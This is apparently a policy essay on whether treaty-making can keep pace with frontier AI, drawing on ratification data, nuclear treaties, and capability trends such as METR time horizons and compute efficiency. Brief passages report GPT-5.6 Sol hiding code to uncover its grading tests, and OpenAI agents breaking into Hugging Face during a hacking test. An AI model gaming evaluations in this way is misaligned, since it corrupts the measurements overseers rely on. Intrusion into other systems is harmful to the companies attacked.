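Winfried Lang, an Austrian ambassador whom Korula consulted, attributed delays to red tape, lack of public interest, opposition from industry, and political or economic changes after the talks ended. The earlier study found that countries took longer to ratify complicated agreements, and suggested that business groups could form coalitions to block them. In the United States, a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A treaty on frontier AI would be complicated, would affect some very rich companies, and would probably need that Senate vote.

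These real waits can replace the three-year wait in the compute cap example, though the yearly halving is still invented. With KEI's median of 1.86 years, the cap is 3.6 times too high when it enters into force, and with Korula's average of 4.16 years, it is about 18 times too high.

Governments sometimes change their laws before a treaty enters into force. States adopted two WIPO treaties on digital copyright in December 1996, and each entered into force in 2002, after its thirtieth ratification. By then the US Congress had passed a law to implement them, in October 1998. The European Union adopted a directive to implement them in 2001, but did not ratify them until December 2009. For these two treaties, the dates of ratification and entry into force overstate how long it took to change the rules that companies faced.

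### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force after 30 years because its drafters named the states that had to ratify it first. Writing it took less than three years, starting in Geneva in January 1994. When India blocked consensus there in August 1996, Australia got around the consensus rule by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3.

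Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule made some sense, since countries might not want to give up testing while a rival could still test. But it gave each of the 44 a veto, including those that had opposed the treaty from the beginning.

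The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing states from eight to nine. More than 170 countries have ratified, and the treaty would have entered into force by about 2000 if any 44 ratifications had been enough. Its member states have still built most of the planned monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

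Drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. If they require ratification by every country with a leading AI laboratory, any one of those countries can stop the treaty for decades. If they do not, the treaty may enter into force without the countries it is most important to restrain.

### Changing a treaty already in force

The founding members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, took an average of 18.58 years to update their bilateral tax treaties, according to a study summarised by De Brauw, a Dutch law firm. The figure includes time when neither side wanted any change, so it does not measure how long governments negotiated. It is also a poor guide to how long a large AI treaty would go without amendment, because it covers treaties between two countries. Still, OECD work on tax avoidance described updating these treaties as "burdensome" and "time-consuming".

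Having more parties also raises the risk that only some will accept a change. States adopted the International Telecommunication Regulations in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet, and revised them in 2012. Russia, Iran and China led the states that wanted changes, while the United States, Canada and several European countries opposed them. According to Kravik, only 89 states signed the new version. It entered into force in 2015, and some countries are now bound by the 1988 rules and others by the 2012 rules.

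The new round of ratifications can be slow too. In KEI's table, the 1978 revision of the convention on new plant varieties took three years to enter into force, and the 1991 revision took seven. States adopted a convention on the safety of fishing vessels in 1977, modified it by a protocol in 1993 and tried again with a new agreement in 2012, but none of the three was in force when Kravik wrote in 2021. Treaties that use the no-objection route avoid these delays.

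### Has treaty-making slowed down?

Kravik, who worked on treaty law at the Norwegian foreign ministry, argues that treaty law has stagnated. He writes that states have deposited fewer than two new multilateral treaties a year with the UN Secretary-General since 2000, compared with at least 34 in every year of the previous five decades. The second number cannot be right, because it would mean at least 1,700 treaties over those 50 years, and the Secretary-General holds only about 600 in total. Kravik probably meant 34 per decade, in which case the rate fell from at least 3.4 a year to under two, which is still a large drop but much smaller than the one he describes.

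States can make fewer treaties without taking longer over each one. Kravik attributes the decline mainly to a lack of willingness. He accepts that states may be tired of treaties and that some institutions have become weaker, but he mostly blames the great powers' inability to agree on new binding rules. Committees that work by consensus make this worse because the least willing state controls the result. The UN committee on outer space, for example, produced five treaties by 1979 and none in the next four decades.

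The same committee's work on space debris also shows that soft law can be slow. The General Assembly asked the committee to give priority to the subject in 1993, and the committee adopted voluntary guidelines 14 years later, in 2007.

The law of the sea is Kravik's main exception. Small coastal states control large areas of ocean, so they can make a useful treaty even if some great powers dislike it. The law also gives states rights, such as control over nearby fisheries, in return for the limits it puts on them. In 2018 Russia, China, the United States and others signed an agreement against unregulated commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, before such fishing had become a problem there. States can therefore sometimes act early, although even this agreement followed about seven years of talks.

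Frontier AI looks more like weapons than fisheries in this respect, because countries without much computing power have little leverage over the few that have most of it.

Kravik's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought that UN talks on cybercrime, which only 79 states had voted to start in 2019, were unlikely to attract much participation beyond their original supporters, but the General Assembly adopted the resulting convention without a vote in December 2024. He also expected states to agree on rules for deep-sea mining within a few years, but they had not done so by the end of 2025. His count of treaties also excludes protocols and amendments, so it would show a decline even if states had switched from writing new treaties to updating old ones.

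## Why some treaties were made within months

At least twice, states have made a binding nuclear treaty within months of deciding they wanted one. Governments had done much of the work years earlier, and they left out the hardest questions.

### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries they affect. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September.

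The reporting treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, entered into force on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Three states consented on the day of adoption (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986), and the treaty took effect 30 days later. States could also apply it provisionally before it was in force. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that most countries with working nuclear power plants promised to observe it voluntarily until then.

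The experts had earlier work to build on. *Multilateral conventions* (Watanabe, 1987) describes how the IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967, and how European states had been signing bilateral agreements on notification and assistance since 1977. In 1984 and 1985 the agency issued guidelines on emergency assistance and on which accidents states should report. The guidelines were not legally binding, but they already covered many of the practical details.

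The new duties were also light. After an accident that might spread dangerous radiation abroad, a state must promptly tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and then pass on data such as the size of the release. Nothing in the convention limits what reactors a state may build or how it runs them. Governments argued about whether to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but left them out of the treaty. The five nuclear-armed states only pledged to disclose any such accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

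### Eight years for reactor safety

Rules on reactor safety itself took much longer. People had suggested a convention on the subject since the 1960s, but states generally did not want to turn the IAEA's recommendations into duties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). A convention could have drawn on existing material, since by 1986 the IAEA had prepared about five codes and 55 guides on the safety of nuclear power plants.

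Governments were slow to support a binding agreement on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident. An international conference backed work towards one only in 1991, and states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident. It entered into force in October 1996. Some states had wanted it to cover the whole nuclear fuel cycle, but after long discussions states agreed to limit it to civil nuclear power plants on land. The convention requires each party to regulate its plants and meet general safety duties. It relies mainly on national reports, which the other parties review every three years, to encourage compliance.

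### Ten days in Moscow

American, British and Soviet negotiators opened talks on a nuclear test ban in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text on 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

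The three governments had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958. They disagreed mainly about underground explosions, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three. In August 1962 the Americans and British had proposed a fallback treaty that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected it, but on 2 July 1963 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept such a ban. The negotiators who met in Moscow two weeks later therefore had a draft to work from and no longer had to agree on inspections.

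The treaty took almost five years, counting from 1958. The compromise also let testing continue underground, where the United States carried out almost all of its later nuclear tests. It conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. States did not adopt a ban on underground tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

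### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

The two fast treaties had several advantages in common.

| Condition | Accident notification, 1986 | Partial test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| A shock | Chernobyl, five months before adoption | The Cuban missile crisis, nine months before the Moscow talks |
| Few necessary parties | Any three states | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union |
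| Text drafted beforehand | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | The Western draft of 1962 |
| Modest duties | Report accidents | Test only underground |
| Low ratification threshold | Three states, with signature enough | Three named states |
| Provisional application | Allowed | No provision for it |

Two treaties picked for their speed cannot prove which of these conditions mattered, but comparing them with AI is still useful.

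An AI disaster could be the shock that prompts a treaty, though disasters do not reliably produce treaties. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and Covid-19. It concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, harms all the major powers equally, and arises in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Covid-19 killed an estimated 19 to 36 million people, but governments disputed its origin and blamed one another. The pandemic agreement they later adopted leaves important commitments non-binding.

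An AI disaster traced to one country's laboratory could easily go the same way. But Chernobyl was also one country's accident, and the Soviet Union still agreed to report future accidents. The paper cites Chernobyl as evidence that a crisis can force through binding rules, but only the rules on notification and assistance came quickly. The paper's main example of success, the response to the financial crisis, is also weak evidence about treaties, because the resulting banking standards, Basel III, are not a treaty.

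An effective treaty on frontier AI would need few countries to take part. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, think it would have to include the United States and China, one country fewer than the Moscow talks needed. But the small number helps only if both countries are willing to join, because the treaty cannot work without them.

There is plenty of draft text for an AI treaty, but researchers and campaigners wrote most of it. By contrast, the 1962 test-ban draft was the official proposal of two of the three governments that had to agree, and the IAEA, which wrote the earlier guidelines, would later run the notification system. Even supporters of an AI treaty disagree about how much computation a training run should involve before it is regulated. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so the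 highest is 10,000 times the lowest.

Some AI treaties would impose more modest duties than others. An AI version of the notification convention might require a government to warn others if someone stole a dangerous model or if its developer lost control of it. Governments might agree to this fairly quickly because it would require little of them. It would be harder to enforce than the nuclear version, though, because other countries can detect radiation from an accident that a government hasn't reported, while a stolen model may leave no trace abroad. A cap on training compute is more like the Convention on Nuclear Safety or a ban on underground nuclear tests, because it restricts something that powerful governments want to do at home.

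Drafters can choose how few ratifications a treaty needs to take effect. A warning system could start with three states, because each state's warnings are useful even if many others have not joined, but a compute cap that bound only three small countries would achieve almost nothing.

Provisional application could help with rules that become outdated. If states had applied the hypothetical compute cap as soon as they chose the number, it would have started at the right level instead of eight times too high.

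However, a government can start sending warnings on its own, while it would usually need a new law to restrict its companies. Many states had to pass legislation for the assistance convention, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it entered into force four months after the notification convention, which was adopted with it.

### Disagreement as the cause of delay

A rival explanation for slow treaties is that states disagree about what they want, and procedure matters little. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this is true of AI. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China, they argue, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Less powerful countries mostly want access to the technology and worry that strict rules would cost them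 investment. The paper concludes that better-designed summits will not resolve these disagreements.

Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* draws a similar conclusion from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the great powers' battle fleets. Good arguments for stopping the naval race had existed for years, he writes, but states acted only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The conference then took less than three months.

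The nuclear record supports this explanation quite well. After the same accident, states working through the same agency agreed on a duty to report accidents within five months but took eight years to agree on reactor safety duties. In 1963 negotiators reached agreement after leaving underground tests out of the ban, without a new negotiating procedure.

Procedure still matters, particularly after a treaty is adopted. The notification convention needed three states to join and entered into force in a month, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety needed 22, including 17 with nuclear reactors, and took more than two years. A consensus rule can also let a few unwilling states delay a large majority, as in the talks on autonomous weapons.

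If disagreement is the main cause of delay, faster procedure alone will not produce a compute cap that the United States or China does not want. But this explanation also implies that treaties are not slow by nature, which weakens the pacing objection. Governments that agreed on an AI rule could adopt it within months, especially if someone had already drafted it.

Leicht also thinks that slow talks can create new disagreements. A government that sees AI as a matter of copyright and deepfakes when negotiations begin may see it as a matter of jobs or military power two years later. It will then want to reopen compromises that its officials made for other reasons. The speed of AI could therefore wreck a treaty even if nothing in its text went out of date. Faster procedure would help, since governments would have less time to change their minds between making a bargain and signing it. But a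 government that later regretted the bargain could still refuse to ratify it.

A deadline does not create agreement either. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviour that no state should allow, and to have them working by the end of 2026. They offered examples but left governments to choose the red lines. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not negotiate treaties, so it offered no way to meet the deadline. In 2026, Chesterman still counted red lines as missing.

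The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 at least involves the two most important governments. Their willingness to talk is weak evidence that they will accept limits soon, since the Soviet Union and the United States discussed a test ban for almost five years before the breakthrough in Moscow. A duty to warn each other about serious AI accidents would be a more realistic early result than a cap on training compute.

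### Agreements that wait for political will

If governments are not ready to accept limits now, they could still agree on what would make limits necessary. Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, under which developers could train powerful models unless official testers found them too dangerous. It would work as follows:

1. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it over time.
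2. Developers above the threshold submit their models for testing during training, and auditors check their security and risk management.
3. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the country responsible for it must ensure that its development pauses.

A government that doubts AI is dangerous might accept this treaty more easily than a fixed cap, because it expects the institutes never to order a pause. The treaty would also reassure a more worried government, so both could sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

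But governments would have to settle it later, when a finding could stop an expensive project. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet establish that a model is safe, and that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country. The United States would then have to rely on Chinese tests of Chinese models, and vice versa, and each would have an obvious reason to doubt a reassuring result. Under the proposal, governments would also have to accept intrusive inspections and audits from the beginning, before anyone had found a dangerous model.

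Another approach is to draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes governments willing. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties with a fixed core and separate modules that negotiators can choose to suit the crisis. They note that the United States had drafted an amendment to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone, phasing down certain greenhouse gases, years before states agreed on one in 2016. This example is only partly encouraging, because those negotiators were adding to a treaty that already had members, funding and regular meetings.

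Under the paper's proposal, states would also agree on a draft treaty's main obligations before the crisis, which seems to require some of the agreement it describes as missing. The paper argues that governments may be more flexible while a text is only a draft. They can leave enforcement and cost sharing until they decide whether to adopt it. But those questions may well divide them most, and a crisis would leave little time to resolve them.

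Leicht wants proposals "in the drawer" too, but much narrower ones. He expects leaders to make the important decisions in emergency meetings with hastily assembled advisers. He thinks they will want short measures against a particular danger, written in the language of the officials who deal with it, and will need to be able to accept one part without the rest. He also warns that speed has risks, citing the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators he thinks ignored experts in their hurry to punish Germany. His favourite model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was narrow and won support from the United States, China and Russia. However, it was a political arrangement rather than a treaty, and the United States left it three years later.

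A draft can also become outdated before governments adopt it. If experts write a compute cap now and governments adopt it after a disaster four years later, the cap will be 16 times too high at the invented rate of yearly halving. Someone would have to keep updating the number, or leave a blank for governments to fill in when they adopt the draft. A duty to report that a model has been stolen would need much less updating, and governments could try it first as a voluntary guideline, as they did with the reporting of nuclear accidents before Chernobyl.

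## Which features of AI change within months and which do not

Some of the features an AI treaty could name do change within months, as the second step of the pacing objection claims, but others take years to change. The times in this table are rough.

| What a rule might name | Example of such a rule | Time before it changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The leading model | A licence for any model as capable as today's best | Weeks or months |
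| A benchmark score | Safety tests for models scoring above 50 per cent | Months |
| Time horizon | Inspections once models can do a week's work | Months |
| Compute needed for a given ability | A cap on training compute | About a year |
| Training methods | Limits on one way of training | A year or two |
| Adoption by firms | Duties on employers that hire with AI | Several years |
| Frontier developers | Audits of named companies | Several years |
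| Very large data centres | Registration of sites and their power supply | Several years for locations, about a year for size |
| Chip supply chain | Licences for chip-making machines | A decade or more |

### Models, tests and training methods

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By late November, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had a new model called Gemini Neon. A treaty that regulated "the leading model" would therefore have to specify both the capability being compared and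 the date of the comparison.

A model keeps its benchmark score when a rival releases something better, but researchers keep replacing the benchmarks because they learn little from a test on which every new model does well. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November 2026 on which the best model scored 12 per cent. A rule triggered by a score of 50 per cent on it would cover no model today. By the time the rule came into force, it might cover every new model, or testers might have moved on to another benchmark.

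Training methods have changed too. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. Since then they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. A treaty written in 2023 about training on text would not have covered much of this later training.

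### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced it. They timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, and models usually finish such tasks faster than people do.

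Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UN's scientific panel uses a range of four to seven months, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*.

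Since May 2026, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

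OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. For example, METR (2026) found that it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would grade them. The model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR considers none of these figures reliable.

A model's measured capability can also change while the model stays the same. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. If a treaty had required inspections at a time horizon of three hours, the revision would have put GPT-5 over the threshold.

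In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the trend and not worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is sensible for forecasting, since at one doubling every four months, progress would cover that difference in less than two months. But applying a legal threshold requires a definite answer about a particular model, which the slope cannot provide.

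### Whether the benchmarks exaggerate

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed were a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first objection, since its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, while real work often involves other people and disputed goals. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving, where METR reports similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

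METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential trend continued on some kinds of work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

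In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

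Naam has a good case that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a workplace, but OpenAI's data show a lot of change within months. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A rule that used either figure as a threshold would have needed revision before most treaties could enter into force.

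Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

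Outsiders cannot easily settle this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the details could help competitors speed up their own research. Treaty negotiators would have the same trouble if they tried to base a threshold on what companies measure in private.

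### How far a number drifts

Suppose states adopt a treaty containing a limit based on time horizons, and horizons double every four months. In KEI's list of agreements outside intellectual property, the median wait between adoption and entry into force was 1.86 years, or 22.3 months. Horizons would double about 5.6 times in that period, growing about 48-fold before the treaty took effect. They would grow more than 1,200-fold over KEI's mean wait of 3.42 years, and about 400-fold over the corrected mean of about 2.9 years.

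The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1.86 years | Growth in 3.42 years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 11-fold | 83-fold |
| Four months | 48-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 200-fold | 17,000-fold |

These are extrapolations, and the larger ones are hard to take literally. From a 12-hour horizon, 48-fold growth would produce a model that could do 14 weeks of full-time work, and 1,200-fold growth one that could do more than seven years of it. METR's tracker could not have confirmed even the 14-week figure.

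It is also unclear how much more dangerous such a model would be. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A model that can do tasks 48 times as long need not be 48 times as dangerous. It might be only slightly more dangerous, or it might now be able to do the one thing the drafters feared.

The level of capability that a compute threshold corresponds to changes as training becomes more efficient. The one-year halving time in the hypothetical compute cap was invented, but researchers have tried to estimate the real one.

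*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly fall by a factor of about 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had reached about four a year.

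A contest to train one small language model as quickly as possible points to a rate at the high end. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Over roughly two years, that is nearly sixfold a year. But the volunteers tuned everything for this one target, including how the program used those particular chips, so larger models may not have improved as much.

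Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If that requirement falls threefold each year, after five years it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²². In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupied 25,000 chips for 93 days. Five years later, a run of the same length would need about 100 of those chips at the threefold rate and about three at the sixfold rate.

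Both figures are extrapolations too, and the lower one may be too low. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the largest efficiency gains appear only when developers train at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, the compute needed for a dangerous ability might fall quickly at first and then level off well above what three chips can supply. But even at the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' interval, the requirement would fall to about 5 × 10²⁴ in five years. A cap of 10²⁶ would then be about 20 times too high.

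### What changes over years

Where advanced chips come from changes slowly, so this arithmetic does not apply to a rule about it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That is longer than either of KEI's averages for the time between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force.

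Which countries lead in AI also changes slowly. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the UN panel's figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent.

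The set of individual developers changes a little faster. METR's tracker, which is incomplete, added more than 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026, from only seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not exist at the start of 2023. A 2022 treaty that named companies would have missed all three, but one that placed duties on the United States and China for any company operating there would have covered them.

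Very large data centres are fixed in place, and they need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Their size, however, changes quickly. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, and their power needs every year. New sites can sometimes be built quickly too. xAI says it set up the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Connecting such a site to enough power usually takes longer, and the UN panel expects energy shortages to limit AI's growth.

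Business adoption of AI is growing more slowly than what models can do. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of EU firms with at least ten employees using some form of AI was 8 per cent in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The share multiplied by two and a half in two years, which is fast for a figure in a business survey. But a time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 64-fold over the same period.

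Treaty drafters can base rules on these slower-changing features. They could require governments to track the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines, register large data centres, or audit whichever companies train frontier models on their territory. They could also require reports of serious incidents or forbid particular outcomes. The pacing objection is too strong because its second step is false for rules of this kind.

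A threshold based on a site's power supply would still go out of date, but at first it would err on the side of safety. If states had to register every data centre above 100 megawatts, the largest sites would still qualify as they grew. Eventually many ordinary sites would qualify too, which would waste inspectors' time. An outdated cap on training compute instead lets dangerous models through.

### Stable rules that miss the danger

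Stable quantities may stop tracking the danger. After five years at the threefold rate, a developer could train the model in the example on 100 chips, which would fit in a few server racks. A register of 100-megawatt sites would still be accurate, but it would miss dangerous work that had moved to smaller sites.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model improved capability more per dollar than training a larger one on text. A compute cap set between the two models' levels would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on training compute to rise again with later models, so the drop may have been temporary, but a legal cap would also have to work during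 such drops.

AI models can also gain ability from computing power used when they run. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering and tend to do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. A company can also run many copies of a model at once. In October 2026, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of use each used $23,000 worth of computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay, about twice as much as in September. A limit on training compute does not restrict any of this. A rule about data centres might, because the same chips can both train and run models, but an inspector counting chips would not learn whether they were training models or running them, or how well.

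Companies will also adapt their products to whatever numerical limit a rule sets. Chip designers can change a specification quickly, even though chip factories may change slowly. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched a restricted chip's computing power but had slower connections that put it outside the rule. The US government did not close this gap until October 2023.

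Incident reports and bans on outcomes avoid these problems because they refer to the harm itself. However, incident reports come too late to prevent a catastrophe such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Drafters therefore have to balance how long a measure will last against how early it warns of danger. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophes will probably need some of the quickly changing numbers as well as the stable duties.

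### If AI spreads slowly

Some researchers think the speed of AI's progress in the laboratory matters much less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, adopting those products, and changing how people and institutions work. They expect the last stages to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years, for example, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. If most of AI's effects depend on similar changes, governments have much longer to write rules than a chart of time horizons suggests.

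Kapoor still finds support for this view in the newest evidence. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. This modest claim about what models can do doesn't by itself show how long businesses and governments will take to use them.

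The view is persuasive for harms that depend on widespread use, such as unfair hiring software or hospitals' reliance on a faulty diagnostic system. A treaty on these harms could take five years and still arrive before most of the harm. But Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving the defences of the systems that attackers would target. They oppose restricting who can build powerful AI, so they would not use the extra time to negotiate a compute cap.

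Some AI harms do not depend on wide adoption. One group with a capable model and a laboratory might cause an epidemic even if most firms had never used AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Companies also use AI to speed up AI research, but this happens mostly inside a few of them, where adoption is already very fast. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used 62 per cent more AI, measured by its price, than in September. For these dangers, the relevant delay is the time between a developer building a new model and someone misusing it or losing control of it, which could be weeks.

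## How rules drafted before ChatGPT coped with generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and brought generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content on request) to a mass market. By then, several international bodies had written rules for AI or were writing them. How those rules fared is a test of the claim that AI rules go out of date.

When ChatGPT came out, the OECD and UNESCO had already finished their texts, both soft law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was negotiating a treaty. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Unlike a treaty, this regional law could be passed by outvoting some member governments, and it applies in every member state without ratification. The G7 group of rich democracies started a new text afterwards.

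| Instrument | Status | Drafted | Response to generative AI | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Soft law | 2018–19 | New definition, then revised principles | 11, then 17 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Soft law | 2020–21 | Separate guidance, same text | 9 |
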